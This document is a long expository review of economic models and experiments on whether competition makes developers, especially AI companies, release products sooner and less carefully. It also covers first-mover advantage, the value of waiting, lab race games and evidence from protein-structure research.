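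In Gan's illustrative calibration, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. Gan took the assumed 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model's companies raced at that speed. The model estimates how much companies would slow down if they all had to follow the common rule. It can't be used to predict how fast they will race, because that speed is an assumption.

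The difference is large because a racing company will delay another month only if that reduces cumulative hazard (the total danger over the period) by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 under the common rule. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

However, the contest matters less than those figures suggest, because the contest and companies' neglect of harm to others reinforce each other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already counted all the danger they created, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Whether the contest or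 the neglect of harm to others matters more therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is, which nobody knows.

Gan also finds that companies move faster when there are more of them. With two companies, the period takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%, while with four it takes under 15 months and the chance is 81%. Companies in this model always spend 5% of their computing power on safety, so the results show the effect of haste but not whether competition would make companies cut that share.

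In Gan's model of three companies, restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one company cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from the common rule. The companies would also abandon a voluntary promise to slow down together, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026 that sets no limit on speed.

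According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a company can convince its rivals that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down too. In Gan's model, this depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving company would have anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

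### Why the models disagree

The models differ in who suffers from a disaster. If a disaster would ruin every developer, each has an extra reason to hurry, because its rival might cause one first. Shared ruin doesn't stop the rivals in Tan's model, but well-designed private liability can. Stafford and colleagues tested a version of their model in which a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it. Neither state then needs to pre-empt the other's accident, but a hostile and capable laggard still gambles because it hates losing. Making developers pay for their own accidents should therefore help, but only if the liability is large compared with what they would lose by being beaten.

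The models also differ on where additional rivals get their resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool among all the companies. In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own computing power, and his main results assume that adding companies doesn't by itself add danger. If each company does add a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as rivals arrive, but total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one company to five.

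Secrecy has opposite effects on safety in different models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they use information about rivals only to judge how hard they need to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep adjusting their speed, and information lets each one notice when the other breaks an understanding to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new models for a while before deploying them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

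AI companies release one model after another and watch each other closely, so the version with repeated choices seems closer to their situation. Gan considers an extreme form of openness in which companies immediately publish every discovery that makes AI more capable. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing everything would also help foreign rivals.

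### Which models support the claim about first movers

| Model | Who takes the least care? | Does that developer deploy first? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The weaker teams, except that all are equally careful if nobody knows any capabilities | No, the strongest team wins |
| Emery and colleagues | Usually the laggard | Sometimes, through luck |
| Polborn | Nobody, because all match the same level | All have the same restrictions |
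| Stafford and colleagues | The laggard, if it is hostile and capable enough | Sometimes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | In a permanent race, both race equally hard | The leader creates the danger, but the follower would do the same in its place |
| Gan | Nobody, when all three companies race | All arrive together |

*Racing to the Precipice* supports the claim that competition makes everyone less safe, including a winner that would have preferred to be careful. Polborn's model and Gan's three-company race support this claim too. *Racing to the Precipice* does not support the narrower claim that the least careful developer wins the race, though it seems an obvious source for it.

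Stafford and colleagues' model gives more support to the narrower claim. In it, a developer that has fallen behind may deploy first by knowingly taking a much larger risk than the leader would need to take, though only under particular conditions.

The popular claim will be true more often when careful developers firmly refuse to match their rivals, as the team with a fixed safety of 0.9 did at the start. By Gan's formula, the one restrained company in his example would need 69 months to finish and its two rivals about 20, so the first mover would certainly be one of the less careful companies. If careful developers give way under pressure, they will end up about as careful as their rivals, and the claim will be true less often.

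## When a developer gains by waiting

A developer chooses when to launch as well as how much care to take. Even a company that cares only about money can gain by waiting, because it may learn something that saves it from an expensive mistake. This gain, which economists call the value of waiting, is largest when a decision is hard to undo and useful information is on its way. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied irreversible investments whose costs and benefits keep changing. They calculated that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until the benefits are about twice the costs.

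### One developer, then a rival

Suppose a product earns its developer 10 if it is safe and does harm of 30 if it is unsafe. The chance that it is unsafe is 20%, and the developer has to pay for a third of any harm. If it releases the product now, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Society bears all the harm, so it expects only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. (This assumes that customers gain nothing beyond what they pay for.)

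Suppose a test would show for certain whether the product is safe, but the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. A safe product would then earn 9, and the developer would scrap an unsafe one. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 to both the developer and society. A selfish developer with no rivals would therefore run the test, even though other people would bear most of the harm from an unsafe product.

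A rival can lead the developer to release at once instead of waiting. If waiting gives the rival half the market, the developer expects only 3.6 from waiting and 6 from releasing at once. Losing slightly more than a sixth of the market would be enough to make it release at once. Making it pay for more of the harm could persuade it to wait again, but its share would have to rise from a third to more than 73%.

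With no rival, the developer would also wait only if the test caught more than 40% of unsafe products. Society would want the developer to wait if the test caught more than about 13%.

The developer that releases at once knows about the danger. It can truthfully say that its launch should do more good than harm, since the expected gain to society is 2. But the risk is hard to justify, because a short test would have removed it. "Reckless" is therefore a reasonable description, although the same managers would have run the test without a rival.

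### Two companies and two periods

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) build a fuller model of this choice in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two identical companies each decide whether to deploy a product in the first period, in the second, or never. A company that deploys in the first period learns by the end of that period whether the product is safe, and can withdraw it if not. A company that waits can run a private test, which never raises a false alarm but may miss a danger.

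If the two products' risks are correlated, as they probably are when AI companies use similar methods, each company can learn about its own product from what happens to its rival's. If only one company deploys in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

In this model, deployment is the most accurate test available, so even a company with no rival may deploy early to learn. Suppose an unsafe product costs the company as much as a safe one earns in a period. If there were only one period, the company would deploy when the chance of danger was below 50%. If there were a second, equally important period in which to use what it learned, and no useful test, it would deploy at any chance up to 67%. It would ignore any test that caught less than half of unsafe products.

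These companies never wait if they expect to make money in the first period, because waiting forfeits all of that period's earnings, rather than only a tenth of the gain as in the earlier example. Choi and colleagues therefore focus on products that would lose money on average in the first period.

The table applies their formulas to two companies whose products are either both safe or both dangerous. A safe product earns 100 in each period and a dangerous one loses 100, and the companies split these amounts if both are selling. Each payoff is a company's expected total over the two periods.

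| Chance of danger | First mover keeps | Test catches | Payoff if both wait | Payoffs if one deploys (first mover / follower) | Payoff if both deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% of the market | Every danger | 22.5 | 26 / 9 | 17.5 | Both deploy |
| 55% | 70% | Every danger | 22.5 | 21.5 / 13.5 | 17.5 | Both deploy or both wait |
| 55% | 60% | Every danger | 22.5 | 17 / 18 | 17.5 | Both wait |
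| 55% | 60% | Half of dangers | 1.9 | 17 / 18 | 17.5 | One deploys |
| 62% | 60% | 70% of dangers | 3.2 | −1.2 / 15.2 | 7 | Both wait |

When the first mover keeps 80% of the market, a company that deploys alone expects to lose 10 in the first period. It then has a 45% chance of holding 80% of a safe market, and that chance is worth 36. Its expected total is 26, more than the 22.5 it would get if both companies waited. Its rival reasons the same way, so both skip a perfect test and deploy, and each ends up with 17.5 instead of 22.5. Choi and colleagues show that competition can cause this kind of premature release even when the law sets liability at a level that would make a single company act in society's interest.

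When the first mover keeps 70%, neither company wants to deploy alone, because deploying alone is worth 21.5 and waiting together is worth 22.5. But a company that expects its rival to deploy will deploy too, because it would get 17.5 by deploying and only 13.5 by waiting. So a company that is willing to wait may still launch early, for fear of missing out, if it hears a rumour that its rival will deploy.

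A promise to wait could work in this case, because neither company would gain by breaking it while the other kept it. If an 80% share were at stake, however, each would gain by breaking it. Choi and colleagues find that fear of missing out leads companies to release too early under a much wider range of conditions.

### Letting a rival take the risk

If the test catches only half of dangers and the first mover keeps 60% of the market, one company deploys and the other watches. The follower enters only if the first mover's product proves safe. Its expected payoff is 18, slightly more than the first mover's 17. If both companies waited, each would expect only 1.9, because they would have to rely on a poor test.

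The two companies have the same information, the same test and the same interest in profit, and either could just as easily have gone first, though an outsider would see one as bold and the other as cautious. The follower free-rides on the first mover's experiment, gaining the knowledge without taking the risk. If its rival had held back, the follower would have deployed the product itself.

Free-riding can also stop anyone from going first. In the last row of the table, the companies would get 7 each if both deployed and only 3.2 each if both waited. But both wait, because each would get more (15.2) by watching its rival deploy than by joining it, and would expect a small loss if it deployed alone.

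Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" relative to the level that would maximise the two companies' combined profits. But if a dangerous product would do enormous harm to the public, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither company deploys in the first period. In that case, companies that wait in order to free-ride protect the public without intending to.

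A company can have another selfish reason to wait, even if it can learn nothing about its own product from its rival's experience. If the rival's product proves dangerous, the rival will withdraw it and leave the whole market to the company that waited. Choi and colleagues find that this motive is strongest when being first brings little advantage.

Delay is therefore weak evidence that a developer is acting on principle. We would learn more from knowing what it would have done without a first mover to watch. A company that postponed a planned launch on hearing that a rival would go first looks like a free-rider. The case for principled caution is stronger if the company was already holding back when nobody else was close to launching.

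For a given first-mover advantage, the mistake companies make depends on how likely the product is to be dangerous. At the stakes used in the table, they may release too early when the chance of danger is a little over 50%. The typical mistake becomes too little entry at about 55% if the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and at about 62% if it keeps 80%. Above 73%, the companies would not deploy in the first period even if they decided together, so competition makes no difference. These figures assume that the companies settle on whichever stable outcome is better for both, which leaves out fear of missing out.

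Similar products can make either mistake more likely. If tests are good, similarity encourages haste, because two companies with safe products will probably compete, which makes an early lead more valuable. If tests are poor, it encourages free-riding, because each company can learn more from the other. Choi and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce haste by supporting AI models that anyone can download, which would weaken the first mover's advantage. They doubt this would be enough and think risky products may also need direct regulation.

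Free-riding works only if the follower survives the first mover's accident. Tan describes earlier research on ordinary investments, including a 2002 model by Weeds in which two rivals both delay investing. If a catastrophe would ruin everyone, waiting doesn't protect the follower. Tan concludes that the value of waiting then falls to roughly zero, though he also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. Developers of the most dangerous technologies may therefore lack a reason to wait that slows down developers of ordinary ones.

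### Learning by testing or by deploying

Waiting is worth more if a developer can learn about hazards without deploying. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes this is possible. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors that switch cannot switch back. Society grows more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, however few sectors are using it. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

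In the paper's worked example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. By the paper's formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

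A better technology can spread more slowly than a worse one, but only when the possible damage is large. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

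Companies in this model adopt too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order, with the companies that endanger others most going first because they have the least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. In such cases, the popular suspicion of first movers would be justified even if every company had judged the risk correctly.

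In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his main model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes them more likely to discover it. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two equally important periods, and does damage of 30 in each if it is harmful. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow it only if the chance of harm was below one in three. A regulator who could withdraw it after the first period should accept a chance of up to one in two, because using it in that period would show whether it is harmful.

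The regulator in this example should be more cautious if nobody can reverse the decision. With a 25% chance of harm, the regulator should allow full use at once if the technology can be withdrawn, but only about three quarters of full use if it cannot. Even when the decision is irreversible, a regulator who expects the technology to do more harm than good may allow some early use, in case the results are reassuring.

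Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when they resemble real use, as they often do for drugs and building materials, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change people's behaviour once everybody uses it, and running the same trial for longer would not reveal the problem.

Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that once students rely on AI chatbots, schools may be unable to remove them even if they damage learning. Gans worries that a short test would find discouraged students and miss the later benefits of personal tutoring. If both are right, schools are an especially hard case, because people can learn about the harm only through use that they cannot undo. Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that early use might teach people about the risks, which could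 justify trying a technology in a few sectors.

Others can check a first mover's claim that it had to deploy in order to learn. They can ask whether an available test would have found the hazard, and whether the company could withdraw the product once the harm appeared. The excuse is weak if the company never looked for harm after the launch.

### Using the delay well

A delay is worth little if nobody uses it to make the product safer. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary draft, Qi (2026) considers a law that makes companies wait for a fixed period between declaring an AI model finished and releasing it. If they cannot change the model during that period, they declare it finished sooner to avoid falling behind competitors. When the required wait is short, they release on the same day as they would have without the law, but the model is worse. This result assumes that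 nobody inspects the model and rejects it during the wait, though allowing time for that would be the main reason to require one. A minimum safety standard works much better in Qi's analysis because a company cannot meet it by stopping work early.

The timing of a pause also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers an AI developer that spends a 12-month lead on safety research. Moving its research computing power to safety makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. An early pause protects all later models. If the developer waits, the models it builds before the pause have less protection, and the pause itself may be more dangerous because the developer already has a more powerful system. Under the paper's standard assumptions, pausing at the start is best. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early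 findings would have gone out of date.

### Releasing to a few people first

A developer can also release a product to a small group and decide about everyone else later. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." A limited release also lets the developer learn, while exposing fewer people to the risks. The paper's example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

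In the model, a trial with more users is more likely to produce useful information, and with enough users it is certain to. If that number is close to the whole population, a developer may learn very little from a small trial. Some doubt remains even after a successful trial, because the long-run effects can differ from what the early users experienced.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and that a regulator cannot see exactly what they believe. A tax on expected harm then fails to produce the right amount of testing, because the regulator doesn't know how each developer will respond to it. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a product needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. This would take the decision away from the most optimistic developer, the one expected to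 act first under the unilateralist's curse.

Who gets a technology early can matter as much as how many people do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that help people both attack and defend computer systems. Defenders who get a model at the same time as attackers may have to do more work just to stay as safe as before. Releasing it to defenders first gives them time to protect themselves, and the developer has to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of delaying the full release. A first mover that gives defenders this head start could be more careful than a follower that releases a similar model to everybody on the same day.

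## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk-taking

Models of racing and waiting assume that developers work out which choice is best for them and make it, but people may not behave that way. Several researchers have had volunteers compete for small sums of money in simplified contests, to see who takes risks and whether having a rival makes people act before they know enough.

### A two-player AI race

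In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

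Players also earned a few points in each round, and Unsafe always earned more than Safe. But choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. The screen showed both players' progress and risk in every round.

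The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, and those predictions failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share was 56% in both groups. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand by letting each player pick one of six gambles, to predict who chose Unsafe, but it did not.

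The first failure is surprising, because the difference in risk had a large effect on the points players could expect. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 each if the maximum risk was 60%, and 7 each if it was 90%.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not playing as their original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was hardly reckless, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each. The gap between 64% and 56% is weak evidence that people respond to the size of a risk, because the groups differed in makeup (69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group). Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

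### Copying a rival

The researchers found the other results by searching 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns after their predictions had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes than confirmed predictions are.

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. After choosing Safe, a player had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This fits the formal models in which developers lower their safety to match a rival's.

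However, the copying effect was less than half as large, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a second analysis that allowed some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others throughout the race. Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs that settled into the same habits early on. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

### Being ahead and having won

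The paper offers only thin support for its title's suggestion that players took more risks when they fell behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two fullest analyses and by about a fifth in the other. Only the first result is statistically significant, and only barely. Both players chose Safe in the same round only a minority of the time. After a player had just chosen Unsafe, a longer lead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

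Race winners, however, had chosen Unsafe more often than losers. The rules guaranteed this, so it isn't evidence about how people behave. Both players had the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe choice added half a step, so the player with more Unsafe choices always won. Real developers can also get ahead through talent, money or luck, so the experiment can't show whether real winners tend to be careless.

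The leader of a race can play more safely than the laggard in the later rounds and still have taken more risks overall. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. Anna chooses Unsafe in the first four rounds and Safe in the last five, and finishes with 11 steps. Ben chooses Safe in the first four rounds, then Unsafe three times and Safe twice, and finishes with 10.5. Anyone who watched only the last five rounds would see a careful leader and a laggard taking chances. But over the whole race, Anna chose Unsafe four times and Ben three, and she won because of the extra risk.

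Being ahead in a race may therefore make people careful, even if those who finish first take more risks overall. The popular claim about first movers is about everything they did up to the launch. A company that tests thoroughly while it leads may be ahead because it skipped tests earlier, and looking only at its current practice would not reveal this.

The winner may be only slightly less careful than the loser. One Unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and wins the whole prize.

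A loser can also be nearly as unsafe as the winner. If one player chooses Unsafe in every round and the other does so in every round except the first, the second player stays half a step behind and loses. With a maximum risk of 90% and nine rounds, the winner can expect about 12 points and the loser about 17, because only the winner can suffer a setback. Someone who judged the players only by their setbacks would blame the winner almost entirely, even though they chose differently in only one round.

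### Professionals who fall behind

In the AI race game, people fell behind because they had chosen Safe more often. They may have been more cautious to begin with, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being behind.

*Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) tested that effect on 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the design described in a 2016 draft, groups of six invested over eight periods, and some groups saw an anonymous league table after each period. Professionals who were behind took more risk when there was a ranking, even if it had no effect on their pay. Students did so only when money depended on their rank. Experiments on students may therefore understate how strongly professionals react to being behind.

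Pride seems to be enough to make people who are behind take more risk. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when everyone learns who won or lost. This made little difference to the 330 professionals in their study, because those who were behind were already taking more risk without it.

League tables that build up over several periods have the same problem as the AI race game, since people's positions result from their own earlier choices. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, solved this by randomly assigning ranks to 805 American finance professionals. In each group of six, the computer gave the top player $54 and the bottom player $31.50, with the others evenly spaced between them. Each player then chose between a certain gain of $2.25 and a gamble with a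 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. Both options paid the same on average. The certain gain was too small to lift anyone past the player above, while winning the gamble could raise a player two ranks and losing it could drop them four.

About 200 of the professionals invested for themselves. The other 604 invested for real clients, who had put in their own money and agreed to bear any losses. The table shows the share of decisions in which professionals gambled, calculated from the researchers' regression results.

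| Whose money was at stake | Top three ranks | Bottom three ranks |
|---|---|---|
| The professional's own | 50% | 62% |
| A client's, with matching pay for the professional | 50% | 60% |
| The same, with a reminder about the client at each decision | 56% | 64% |
| A client's, with fixed pay of $45 for the professional | 61% | 60% |

Professionals who were behind gambled 8 to 12 percentage points more often whenever their own pay depended on the result. They did this with clients' money almost as readily as with their own, and reminding them about the client did not make them more cautious. The computer had assigned the ranks, so being behind must have caused the difference. This is better evidence than the AI race game that laggards gamble, as hostile and capable laggards do in some formal race models.

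With fixed pay, the gap in risk-taking between leaders and laggards disappeared. The table suggests that this happened because leaders gambled more often, while laggards gambled about as often as before. Professionals with nothing of their own at stake may have had less reason to protect a good position. This evidence is only suggestive, because the fixed-pay results don't differ reliably from those in the row above.

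All these differences are modest, and professionals at the top still gambled at least half the time. The gamble cost clients nothing on average, though it exposed them to larger losses. Someone willing to take a fair gamble with a client's money might refuse one that was likely to hurt the client.

### Acting on less information

Players in the contests described so far could not decide when to stop preparing and act. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) studied that decision with 260 students. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles and guessed whether most of them hid yellow or blue. Clicking a tile revealed its colour. In the basic version, students could reveal one tile per second and moved on to a new grid whenever they made a guess. A correct guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point.

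Some students played alone for 20 minutes, so they also had a reason to work quickly. Others competed against the recorded performance of an earlier student and earned nothing for a guess if the recorded rival had already guessed correctly. Students with a rival revealed 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing than those who played alone, and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance, and the journal had accepted the design before they ran the main experiment, so this evidence is firmer than the exploratory results from the AI race.

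Competition might also make people work harder, which could let a developer finish sooner without skipping anything. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex made half of the students solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so those with a rival could have kept up their accuracy by calculating faster. Instead, they solved the problems at almost the same speed as students playing alone, revealed 3.1 fewer tiles, and were again 7 points less accurate. The result on effort is inconclusive by the researchers' own standard, and other experiments have found that competition does increase effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest, as one explanation, that guessing early is easier than working faster.

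*Decisions from experience* found a larger effect among 277 people who could sample their options before choosing between them. On average, people took about 14 samples when they were alone and about 4 when they had competitors, and their choices were worse overall when they had competitors. But the paper notes that searching so little may be efficient under competition, since an option that a rival has already taken is worth nothing to a slower searcher.

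The same is true of the tile game, where hurrying was often the sensible way to earn points. Hurrying there is therefore not evidence of poor judgment or indifference to danger.

Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player whose rival guesses after only a few tiles does best by revealing many, because the hasty rival is often wrong and leaves the point for someone who took longer. Real markets work this way only if the first product's failure leaves room for a second. The rivals in the experiment were recordings of people who had played alone. Two live competitors, each worried that the other would guess first, might have guessed even earlier.

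Smaller rewards for being first could reduce the pressure. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* describes a later computer simulation of scientists competing to publish. The simulated scientists ran better studies when journals offered "scoop protection", which lets scientists publish a finding even if a rival publishes it first.

### Overconfident entry

A company may also rush into a market because it overrates its own ability. Camerer and Lovallo tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Each player had $10 and decided each round whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. The best-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there were five more entrants than the market had room for, their combined profit was zero.

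Chance determined the players' ranks in half of the rounds, and performance on puzzles or a quiz determined them in the other half. Since the same people played both halves, the researchers could separate confidence in one's own skill from a general taste for risk. More people entered when skill mattered. Entry was highest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count, apparently because they forgot that the other volunteers would be skilled too. They entered even though their own forecasts implied low average profits, so underestimating the number of entrants does not fully explain their decisions.

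This result has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions contained only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill mattered. People who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less than others, the opposite of the original finding. This was mainly because the women among them stayed out more often, a sensible choice given that they did worse than the men on a quiz about sport and current events. A second experiment used addition problems, which men and women solved equally well, and found no sign of overconfident entry.

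The replication differed from the original experiment in some ways, such as using mazes instead of brain-teasers in two sessions. But if the effect depends this much on the participants and the task, it can't support a general claim that the first companies to enter a market are overconfident.

Even the original result would be weak evidence about first movers. All the players decided at the same time, so none entered first. They also misjudged how they compared with their competitors, which is different from misjudging how dangerous a product is.

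### What the contests leave out

No bystander could get hurt in any of these experiments. Players lost some points for a setback in the AI race and 15 cents for a wrong guess about the tiles. The finance clients could lose real money, but they had read the rules and given written consent. The experiments can therefore show that people knowingly take risks under competition, which is one part of recklessness, but not whether they would impose those risks on strangers who never agreed to them. Some might hold back, given the dislike of responsibility that Lewis and colleagues found.

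The players also decided alone, and in the AI race they did so within two minutes, whereas in a company an engineer can object to a launch and a board can delay it. A £2 prize is also a poor substitute for control of a market. A larger prize would tempt people more, but the prospect of a real disaster might frighten them, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

The experiment also gave nobody a way to inspect a player who chose Unsafe, impose a fine or stop the race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments add monitoring, liability or an agreed slowdown. They acknowledge that every race in their experiment had two rivals and the same prize. Because no group developed the technology without a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to having one.

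Of the participants in these studies, the finance professionals most resemble managers under competitive pressure. Lewis and colleagues also tested AI researchers, but not in a race. A more informative experiment would recruit people who make launch decisions for a living, randomly give some of them a head start, and make a third party bear the losses from accidents. Researchers could then compare how careful the leaders and laggards were, and separately record who launched first.

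## What being first pays and what haste costs

Volunteers in an experiment have little at stake, but a scientist's career can depend on publishing a discovery first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how this pressure affects the quality of work in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

To find a protein's shape, a scientist usually grows the protein into a crystal, fires X-rays at it and records how they scatter. She then builds a model of the protein and adjusts it until it fits the data well enough. She can save time by settling for a poor crystal or a rough model. Other scientists can see how good the result is, because journals require authors to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

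The archive scores every structure in the same way. One score, the resolution, is the finest detail visible in the X-ray data. Another measures how well the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it. A third counts the places where the protein's chain bends at unrealistic angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so authors cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined all three into one index of quality.

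Researchers also report when they collected their X-ray data, and the archive records when they deposited the finished structure. The time between the two dates is a measure of how long they worked. It leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be the longest step, so the results on time are less reliable than those on quality.

### Better prizes, worse work

Competition is harder to measure, because a scientist may hurry to beat a rival who doesn't exist. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how attractive each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure. They used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure. They call this prediction the project's potential, and expected projects with more potential to attract more rivals.

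The archive supports that expectation. Hill and Stein compared high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile of the ranking) with low-potential ones (the 10th). Two teams raced for about 10% of the high-potential structures and about 6% of the low-potential ones. Scientists typically took nearly 22 months to finish a low-potential structure and about two and a half months less to finish a high-potential one. The high-potential structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is roughly enough to move an average structure into the worst quarter.

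Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, because careless scientists might prefer the proteins that others were likely to want. The gap in quality only shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, so the same people did worse work on those proteins, although the difference in working time was no longer statistically significant. This looks more like competition hurrying everyone than like a few people being reckless.

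Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Larger proteins tend to have worse scores, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Size doesn't capture every difficulty, so Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins with less reason to hurry.

### Scientists with less to gain from being first

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible, offer a comparison. They published 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists. If important proteins are simply harder to solve, the quality of structures should fall just as steeply with a protein's importance for both kinds of scientist.

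Quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations for the genomics groups and 0.65 for everyone else. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may feel some competition too. The two kinds of scientist did about equally well on the least promising proteins, so better equipment or greater skill at the genomics groups probably doesn't explain the gap.

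The genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while other scientists did the reverse. Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of carelessness, since the faster groups here weren't the careless ones.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Those told that a rival was very unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish, while those told that one was very likely expected to take 11. Those expecting a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, with a checking score 3.4% lower. A larger survey of researchers in other fields gave broadly similar results. Only about 9% of the scientists contacted gave usable replies, and people may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

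One result fits the story less well. Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not meaningfully worse. Hill and Stein reply that being in a race is a noisy measure of how much competition the scientists feared. That is true, but noise should also obscure the link between racing and finishing sooner, which is clear. The teams in actual races may have been more skilled, which would hide some of the damage from hurrying.

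### Winners and losers of the same race

These results concern contested projects and don't show whether the team that won a race was more careless than the team that lost, which is closer to the popular claim about first movers.

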